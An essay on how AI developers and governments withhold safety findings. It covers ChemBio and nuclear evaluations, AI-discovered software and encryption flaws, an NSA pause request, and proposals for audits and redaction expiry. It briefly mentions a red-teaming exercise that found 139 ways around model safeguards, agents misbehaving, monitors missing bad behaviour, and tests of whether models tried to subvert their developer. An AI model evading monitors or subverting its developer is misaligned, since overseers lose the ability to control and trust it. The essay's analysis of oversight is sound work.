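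*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each company published useful details that the others left out, which suggests that many of the gaps were not due to hazard. All three reports were weak on sample questions and on how testers prompted the models. Caution might explain the missing questions, although a redacted example would have helped. It hardly explains the missing details about prompting.

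### Nuclear tests and government institutes

Readers learn much less about the nuclear risks of AI models. US law classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out, and the automatic declassification of older records does not apply to it. Anthropic therefore does not test its models for nuclear risks itself. According to its May 2025 report on Claude 4, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for US nuclear weapons, tests them instead. The agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance with Anthropic, which does not publish the results.

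Readers learn that qualified experts looked at the model and that Anthropic later released it, but not whether the experts found a problem or how serious it was. However, a developer can evidently publish how often a nuclear safeguard fails without revealing nuclear secrets. In August 2025, Anthropic published figures for a filter it had built with the agency to spot dangerous nuclear conversations. In a trial on several hundred artificial prompts, the filter caught about 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

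Government institutes that test AI models have more choice about what to publish, but they depend on developers for access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The US institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them because anyone can download the weights. An institute that criticises an unreleased American model has to consider whether the developer will give it access to the next one.

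The British institute announced in early 2024 that it would keep its methods confidential so that developers couldn't tailor models to the tests. It would publish only selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national security information. That May it reported that several models had answered expert questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. It identified the five models it had tested only by colours, so customers could not tell which company's model had produced which results.

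Governments can also withhold test results for being politically awkward. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped organise, and found 139 new ways around safeguards. Meta's Llama, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* cites a Wired report that officials shelved the finished study to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The government declined to comment. It might have been reasonable to withhold some of the 139 methods while companies fixed the weaknesses, but that would not justify shelving the whole report.

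### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers had a rule for ending this kind of secrecy long before AI could find flaws. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers and tells them when the details will become public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they fix it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update, then publishes the technical details. If they don't, the team publishes the details at the deadline. The team shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

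In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product had a flaw and when the deadline would expire. Users then know that a problem exists, though not how to exploit it.

This sunset rule works without a statute because the finder can always publish. The company that would be embarrassed by the flaw can't extend the secrecy on its own. But when a risk report is redacted, the company with the most to lose from publication usually decides how long to withhold the passage.

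The rule depends on maintainers keeping up with reports, and AI has made this much less likely. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. In November 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported on a critical review of the ledger by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Many of the reports may have been recent, so the low proportion doesn't prove failure, but it makes a fixed deadline awkward. If Anthropic enforced one, it could publish thousands of unfixed flaws at once, many of them in software that volunteers maintain, while repeated extensions would make the deadline largely meaningless.

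The ledger's totals alone do not let outsiders verify the findings that Anthropic is withholding. A security researcher can compare the entry for a fixed flaw with the maintainers' patch and judge whether the flaw was real and serious. For a pending entry, the researcher needs a way to check later that Anthropic had found what it claimed when it made the claim.

A cryptographic hash can provide this. It is a short string of characters computed from a document, and changing even a comma produces a completely different string. A company that publishes the hash now and the document later can prove that it had already written the document when it published the hash. In its April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, Anthropic published hashes for undisclosed flaws and promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Any pending ledger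 entry with such a hash could be checked the same way. The method can't reveal flaws that Anthropic never listed.

Publishing a hash can also reveal the information it was meant to hide. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reports that in late November 2026 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the title of an unpublished Anthropic paper. Hoskinson had not added random text to the title before hashing it, so people could guess likely titles and hash each one until one matched. They had the title by the next morning.

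Secrecy about a flaw can also end before the fix is ready. In October 2026, two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites, became publicly known while its maintainers were still preparing fixes. Researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models. The Next Web reported that the maintainers released emergency fixes on October 21. According to TechTarget's later account, many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before they were repaired, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

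The fear was reasonable, because an attacker can learn from even a vague rumour where to point a model that is good at finding flaws. Once a patch is out, attackers can also compare the old code with the fixed code. By October 26, SC Media UK had reported successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers but no mass exploitation. Five days without reported mass exploitation don't show that the leak was harmless, since sites that limited access may have avoided attacks by doing so. But the episode shows why anyone withholding a flaw also needs a plan for what to publish if it leaks.

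### Code-breaking findings in 2026

Anthropic has published some of its models' attacks on encryption and withheld others. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use, so there was little reason to withhold the details.

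Outsiders could check the HAWK result more easily than the AES result. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the HAWK attack ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result only sped up an attack that remained impractical. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

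In November Anthropic let outside cryptographers review new results on lattices before it published them. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind the main "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic shared the work on November 16, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*, and published four papers on November 30. The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new group of more than 20 cryptographers, released an assessment that found no danger to the current standards.

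Two weeks of secrecy led to rumours that AI had cracked the internet's encryption. Thezvi quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who blamed everyone who had kept the secret for causing "unnecessary panic". Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, thought that people should have waited for the disclosure and that the group's review was the important part of the story. Knodel has the better argument, because Anthropic could not know that the result was harmless until experts had tried to extend it, and it then published the papers and proofs for everyone to test.

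### The finding that stayed secret

On December 2, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the warning did not concern Anthropic's published papers.

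The agencies named neither the companies nor the affected systems, but within hours experts worked out which systems were probably affected. The NSA's guidance left the post-quantum standards unchanged and allowed larger versions of some older methods as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". NBC News then cited an unnamed source who identified two such curves, P-256 and Curve25519, according to HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography*.

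In elliptic-curve cryptography, a private key is a secret number, and the public key is a point on a curve calculated from it. Calculating the point is easy, but working back to the number should be practically impossible. For a good 256-bit curve, the best method previously known to the public for an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. Cryptographers may call a curve broken if someone finds a much faster method, even one too slow to use. A method that needed 2^100 steps would be about 270 million times faster, yet a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still take around 40,000 years. The public does not know how fast the new attack is. If it needed only 2^70 steps, the same machine could finish in about 20 minutes, and the threat would be immediate.

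Companies that had not been told of the discoveries had to act on guesses. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that both browser makers moved to drop P-256 within two days, although just over half of the website certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. Google plans to show a full-page warning on sites that still use such certificates after March 15. Mozilla wrote in *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* that nobody had told it what the discoveries were. Its engineers assumed that a well-resourced state might now be able to break at least one widely used system.

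The agencies withheld both the name of the weak system, which is mainly what defenders need, and the method, which attackers need. One argument for withholding the name is that it would tell rival researchers where to look, as with PHP. But specialists could infer the likely answer from the NSA guidance on the first day, so withholding the name now mostly disadvantages people who can't interpret that guidance and don't employ anyone who can.

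### A request to stop

On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Any further work would go to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the story relied on unnamed sources and that the NSA made the request some weeks before the story appeared, and before rumours began circulating online. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break encryption.

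VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reported the request and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. He added that Google had also disclosed faster progress than expected, though to a lesser extent. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. This is a reason to stop the research itself, because China can't steal a method from a company that hasn't developed it.

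On December 5 OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some current encryption while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the government. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a request to pause. The companies defended cryptographic testing as a way to give defenders time, and an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), said this appeared to confirm that the tests were continuing.

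The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while people assess and repair the damage, but objects to slowing the research. People trust modern encryption because it has survived decades of open attack, and she doubts that a mathematical discovery can be contained within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest would make the same case.

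Her point about containment is weaker if a pause only has to last a few months. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who expects OpenAI's internal stop to help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. That time could be valuable while millions of websites replace their certificates. However, the same research shows whether the replacements are safe, as Anthropic's lattice papers did. A pause limited to attacks on the systems everyone is already abandoning would do less harm than one covering all of cryptography. The public doesn't know which kind the NSA requested.

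### The voluntary review of 1981

The NSA tried a milder arrangement more than 40 years ago, when university researchers began publishing work on encryption, a field the government had almost monopolized. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then argued publicly that open research could damage national security. A group convened by the American Council on Education considered and rejected compulsory review.

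In its February 1981 report, the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency would explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish even if the committee advised against it. Davida, who belonged to the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review would harm research.

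The limits of that system became obvious in 1989. The NSA objected to a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and the company withheld it. Someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The 1981 plan applied to finished papers, so the research continued, whereas the NSA reportedly asked the AI companies to stop working. Researchers in 1981 also knew the procedure in advance and could appeal. The public learned of the 2026 request from unnamed sources, and no appeal procedure is publicly known.

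AI companies may also find it harder to refuse government requests for secrecy than professors did. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may treat a request as an order. The public still does not know which models the administration stopped or why.

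### Checking a secret and ending it

The companies and the government decided together what to disclose about the encryption weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has at least looked at the claim, and its technical director, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. No independent group is publicly known to have reviewed the secret finding the way the cryptographers reviewed the lattice papers, or to have judged whether the companies are withholding more than they need to.

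Outsiders could check some claims of this kind without learning the method. If an attack is fast enough to run, its discoverer can demonstrate it by recovering a private key in a test that outsiders set. Google provided a precedent for slower attacks in March 2026, when its researchers estimated that a future quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic curves with far fewer resources than people had thought. They kept the attack's design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof, which let others confirm that the design existed and met its stated limits. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing comparable about their finding.

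They have also given no date or event that would end the secrecy. The obvious equivalent of a software patch is replacing the weak systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, while a presidential order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035. Forged signatures will stop working once browsers and other software reject the old curves. But the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic to read later, and nobody can re-encrypt the copies they hold. The method could remain dangerous for as long as a medical record or diplomatic cable intercepted in 2026 remains sensitive.

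## Proposals for criteria, independent review and expiry

In late September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page accord on advanced AI. The companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The promise is voluntary, and the signatories did not settle how the review should work. Researchers and developers have proposed several approaches since 2025, which differ mainly over how much of the evidence the public should see.

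### Verdicts or evidence

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI partly over limits on what he could publish, now works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes audits of AI companies. Several co-authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would gain work from the plan.

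Under the proposal, the auditor would write one full report. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would read all of it. Other employees and government bodies could receive a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of what the auditor examined, what it concluded and how confident it was, along with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. If the company and the auditor disagreed about a redaction, they would go to arbitration.

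Arbitration would be a big change. METR could criticise Anthropic's redactions, but Anthropic made the final decision. An arbitrator could overrule the company, as the appeals panel for classified records can overrule a government department.

The public would still receive mostly a verdict, though. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of AI loss of control is too young for a verdict to be enough. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify cleanly. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face inquiry, wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, with redactions for intellectual property. Outsiders could then form their own views and notice which evaluators are too friendly to the companies.

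Cotra also points out that competing developers learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. So if a company keeps its monitoring methods secret, the people best placed to copy them may not learn about them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, according to the terms thezvi quotes. One of them, that models have not attempted to subvert their developer during internal use, is specific enough to be falsified. But an evaluator who starts from the developer's claims can easily miss what the developer chose not to claim. Apollo plans to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should help a little.

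The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, is more cautious. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information from biological tests by who may see it: the public, trusted experts only, or nobody outside the company. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this is safe. That is the right default for a laboratory protocol but a poor one for an overall score, because nothing is released until somebody becomes confident, and the developer has no reason to hurry.

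METR published its views on what companies should share about risk in June 2025. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies and the federal government should publish more about what leading models can do, how well safeguards work, and incidents in which agents misbehave (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

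### After something goes wrong

METR's July 2026 plan for investigating incidents proposes more access for outside researchers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They should also be able to search the training data to see how often the model did something similar during training. For a deeper inquiry, the developer could remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

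METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts for the public sooner. This division is sensible because other companies may need to know quickly what happened, while the public rarely needs to know the cause within a week.

In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, including training code, to assess unreleased models. OpenAI acknowledged that the project it agreed on with METR in November was narrower than that proposal.

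Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to remove the need for a company's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes their proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The new body could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, an investigation would begin only after a clear trigger and cover only the incident, and the law would shield some confidential information. Taxpayers would presumably fund the body.

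The proposal deals best with a company that refuses to cooperate. It would do little about a redaction in an ordinary risk report, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

### A closed list of grounds

None of these proposals includes a complete list of permitted reasons for secrecy. Anthropic and OpenAI give only examples, while the laws in California and New York list broad headings without tests. In a closed list, every reason that doesn't appear is forbidden, and the developer has to show something specific for each reason that does. It could look like this:

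| Ground | What the developer must show about the passage |
|---|---|
| Misuse | It would give an attacker a method, material or target that is hard to find elsewhere |
| Security | It would help someone get past a particular defence still in use |
| Trade secret | A competitor who doesn't already know it could use it to build or improve a model |
| Privacy | It would identify a private individual |
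| Legal duty | A specific law, classification or court order forbids publication |

This list leaves out contracts as a ground for withholding because a developer can create one whenever it likes. The trade secret ground already covers a supplier's real trade secrets. National security has no separate entry because information that would help a hostile state attack someone falls under misuse or security, and classified information falls under legal duty.

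The developer also needs a list of facts that it may never withhold, whatever the ground:

- the overall result of each test for a dangerous ability, its margin of error, and the threshold for concern
- which model the developer tested, whether safeguards were on, and whether anyone is using the model
- the share of the company's AI agents' work that its monitors cover, and how often its safeguards fail in tests
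- the date, type and severity of each serious incident, once those affected have been told
- the place, length and ground of each redaction, and which conclusion the missing text supports

Most of these facts fall under Painter's three subjects. Where the two lists conflict, this list has to take precedence, because otherwise a company could cite "security" to remove any number it disliked.

The proposal would have required Anthropic to publish the date, type and severity of the incident it redacted in August 2026, but would have let it withhold details that met one of the five tests.

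The lists also work fairly well for the OpenAI model whose new design made its reasoning harder to monitor. The design is a trade secret, but OpenAI could publish how much more often monitors miss bad behaviour, which is a fact about safeguards, without describing the design.

Disclosure rules are harder to set for gaps in monitoring. Suppose that a company's monitors cover none of the agent sessions that handle its model weights. Publishing a figure for those sessions alone would show a thief that they are unmonitored. Requiring only a company-wide figure would avoid this, but the average could hide the worst gap. A better rule would let the company delay the detailed figure for up to 30 days while it closes the gap. The company would still have to publish the figure, and the deadline would give it a reason to act quickly.

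A written rule alone could not have settled what to withhold about the encryption weaknesses found in 2026. The method of attack clearly meets the misuse test. The names of the affected systems arguably met it too until experts identified them, so a reviewer would have had to weigh the risk of helping attackers against the defenders' need to know. A government request for silence would not decide the matter, because it would not be legally binding.

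A closed list can also be too strict. METR once accepted Anthropic's redaction of material that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. If such a passage gave the price of a computing contract, a competitor could use the price in its own negotiations but not to build a model, so the trade secret ground would not cover it. Publishing the price would hurt the company without helping readers understand the risk. In practice, the company would delete the sentence before finishing the report.

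### Leaving things out instead

The most serious objection to strict rules about redaction is that if a company has to mark and defend everything it blacks out, it has a reason to leave sensitive information out of its reports altogether. Anthropic has already published a section that relied heavily on private evidence but had no redactions under review, though there is no sign that it did so to avoid marking redactions.

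The list of facts that a developer may never withhold is a partial answer, because a developer that leaves out a required test result breaks the rule whether it blacked out the result or never put it in the report. But nobody can list every important fact in advance. A list written in 2025 would probably not have required Anthropic to describe the platforms where outside contractors rated its models, and those platforms turned out to have no biological filters.

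Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to look for omissions. Auditors could sample company logs at random, compare public documents with private ones, and offer employees protected channels and even rewards for reporting concealment. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. This last idea is particularly useful because companies would face a consequence for staying silent.

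However, they treat reliable checks for omission as part of the two highest levels of audit, which are not yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought that even with early investment, the lower of the two might arrive in early 2027. The level they now recommend for the leading developers involves months of work and direct evidence. It should catch carelessness and selective reporting of favourable test results, but not a long-running effort to hide something.

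Closer inspection could also make staff write less down. An engineer who expects an outsider to read an internal message may raise a worry in person instead, leaving no record. Direct evidence from AI companies is scarce. Thezvi thinks the October dismissals could discourage OpenAI's staff from sharing information with outside assessors, on top of the company's formal limits, but this concerns conversation more than records. The effect is still plausible, and the same worry led a US court in 1992 to protect volunteered reports about nuclear safety.

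The best response is to treat records and opinions differently. Computers generate test results, access logs and agent transcripts, so the prospect of review doesn't make these records less candid. Developers can be required to keep them, much as airlines must preserve wreckage after a crash. Private arguments among staff deserve more protection because people may be less candid if they expect a reviewer to read what they say. This is why the list of facts that developers must publish omits internal dissent, despite its value. A company could reasonably publish that a senior safety employee had formally objected, and on what subject, without naming the employee or quoting the objection.

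### Checking everything or a sample

A reviewer can check every redaction or a random sample. Suppose a developer makes 40 redactions in a year and five of them are unfounded. If the reviewer independently selects each redaction with a probability of 25%, they will check about ten. The chance of missing all five unfounded redactions is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, so the reviewer has about a 76% chance of examining at least one.

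If the reviewer checks a share *p* of the claims and *k* of them are unfounded, the chance that the reviewer examines at least one unfounded claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Share checked | 1 unfounded claim | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 25% | 25% | 44% | 76% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% |

Random checks work well against a company that routinely claims confidentiality too broadly, but if a company hides one terrible result, a 25% sample will miss it three times out of four.

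The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every unfounded claim they examine. If they mistakenly believe half of those claims, the 76% falls to 49%.

Examining one claim also doesn't expose the others. On average, a 25% sample contains only 1.25 of the five unfounded redactions. If finding one unfounded redaction triggered a check of all the redactions, a reviewer who recognises every unfounded claim they examine would find an average of 3.8 of the five, while a company with no unfounded redactions would still face only ten checks.

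Whether checks deter unfounded redactions also depends on the penalty. If each redaction has a 25% chance of being checked, a company that makes an unfounded one keeps the benefit three times out of four and pays the fine the other time, so the fine must be more than three times the benefit to deter it. California's maximum fine is $1 million, so even if a court always imposed it, a 25% check would deter only redactions worth less than about $330,000. Fear of bad publicity could add to the deterrent, but it is unreliable when the hidden result would itself be bad publicity.

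For risk reports, checking every redaction is fairly clearly better than checking a random sample. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions, and METR read them all. Sampling one or two would have saved almost no work. Random selection makes more sense for large collections such as transcripts, incident logs and test questions. US chemicals law similarly combines near-complete checks of some confidentiality claims with samples of others.

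### What review costs and who pays

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. The more thorough audit they recommend for leading developers might cost $1 million or more, and continuous audits might cost several million a year. They call these figures very uncertain. For any company covered by California's main duties, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A check of redactions alone would cost much less. The shortage of qualified people is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost.

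The source of an assessor's funding matters more than the amount. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. They cite research showing that this kind of incentive systematically biases financial auditors' findings in favour of management. Their best-known example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it and overlooked signs of fraud.

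Anthropic has chosen to pay its first embedded evaluator directly. It announced in September 2026 that Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, would examine its models, and each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture could survive losing one customer, but the Faculty staff who do this work may feel less secure.

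METR pays for its own work and says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Independent funding removes the most direct form of pressure, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

In an open letter published the same day as the Accenture deal, more than 100 researchers said that, at a minimum, AI developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on the evaluator's findings. Brundage and colleagues would go further and move away from payment by the audited company. They wanted to see progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

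### Access as leverage

Even a well-funded reviewer needs the company to grant access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

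Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. This seems backwards, because a new firm hoping for a second contract is the most likely to soften its findings and so most needs protection from a veto. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

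If every developer had to accept the same contract terms on access and publication, none could shop around for an obliging reviewer. It would help even more if a separate body chose the reviewer and guaranteed access for several years, so that one harsh report didn't end the relationship. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit regulator of auditors, modelled on the body that oversees American financial auditors, which could also revoke the credentials of those who do poor work.

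Reuters reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The companies have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Each extra organisation that holds a secret gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

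A reviewer can often read confidential material without taking it off-site. The Straits Times reported that during a test of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, the outside researchers used company devices that never left the building. Companies preparing a merger use similar arrangements, in which a small team reads sensitive files and stays out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. A reviewer checking redactions needs only the full report, a place to read it and someone to answer questions, which is far less access than an embedded evaluator needs.

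The other precautions have drawbacks. An employee who watches an evaluator also learns which colleagues talk to the evaluator. A ban on working at two companies makes leaks less likely, but also makes it harder to notice that one company withholds what another publishes. Because there are so few qualified reviewers, a waiting period between companies would be better than a ban for people who have seen architectures or training methods. People who have only checked redactions would not need a waiting period.

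### When secrecy should end

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no date on which a redaction expires. The EU's general regulation on public access to documents usually ends protection after 30 years, by which time today's models will be obsolete.

Developers have sometimes chosen to set dates for reviewing or ending confidentiality. OpenAI promised to reconsider its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model after six months, Google DeepMind reportedly holds back some papers for six months, and Anthropic set a limit of 135 days for publishing details of certain software flaws. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to expire too, either after a fixed time or when the model changes enough to make them unreliable. That would stop a company from relying on an old conclusion, but it would not release the confidential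 evidence behind it.

An expiry rule for redactions needs different terms for different kinds of information:

| Information | First term | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, computing power and other commercial details | 1 year | The company publishes, unless it shows that competitors could still profit |
| Training methods and model designs | 2 years | The same |
| A gap in a defence | Until the repair, up to 90 days | A reviewer decides on any extension |
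| Harmless test questions | Until the company retires the test | The company publishes |
| Instructions for a weapon or a lasting method of attack | 5 years | A reviewer checks whether the danger remains, and can renew any number of times |

The exact numbers are debatable. Commercial terms are short because competitors catch up. The amount of computing power behind a model may be valuable in the month of its release but mostly of historical interest two years later. A recipe for a pathogen doesn't become outdated like this, and better equipment could make it more dangerous.

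The default when a confidentiality term expires matters as much as the term's length. Commercial details should become public unless the company acts, because a mistaken release costs it some money. Nobody can take back a mistaken release of dangerous instructions, so these should stay secret until a reviewer clears them, and a missed deadline should only trigger an alert to the reviewer.

Renewals can easily become routine. The ten-year terms in US chemicals law began expiring too recently to show whether this will happen. One safeguard is to require a new reason and a different reviewer for each renewal. Another is to publish how many redactions each company has renewed.

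Reviewing redactions is less of a burden for AI developers than reviewing classified records was for officials, who faced hundreds of millions of pages. If a developer publishes three risk reports a year with five redactions in each, it has to reconsider about 15 passages a year. Incident logs would add more, but automated searches could pick out the records whose terms are ending.

Someone also has to be able to enforce a redaction's expiry date. Disclosure deadlines for software flaws work because the person who found the flaw can publish it. Only the company and perhaps a reviewer have the text removed from a risk report, and the reviewer has usually signed an agreement not to disclose it. That agreement would need to expire on the same date as the redaction, or a regulator would need the power to order publication.

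Developers should have to keep the full text for at least as long as the redaction lasts, including renewals. SB 53 requires them to keep unredacted versions for five years, so a company could lawfully delete a passage just as a five-year redaction ended.

The company could also alter a redacted passage before releasing it. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, with some random text added, on the day it publishes the redacted version. It would need a separate hash for each redacted passage, since the passages would be released at different times. When a passage's term ended, anyone could check that the released text matched the original.
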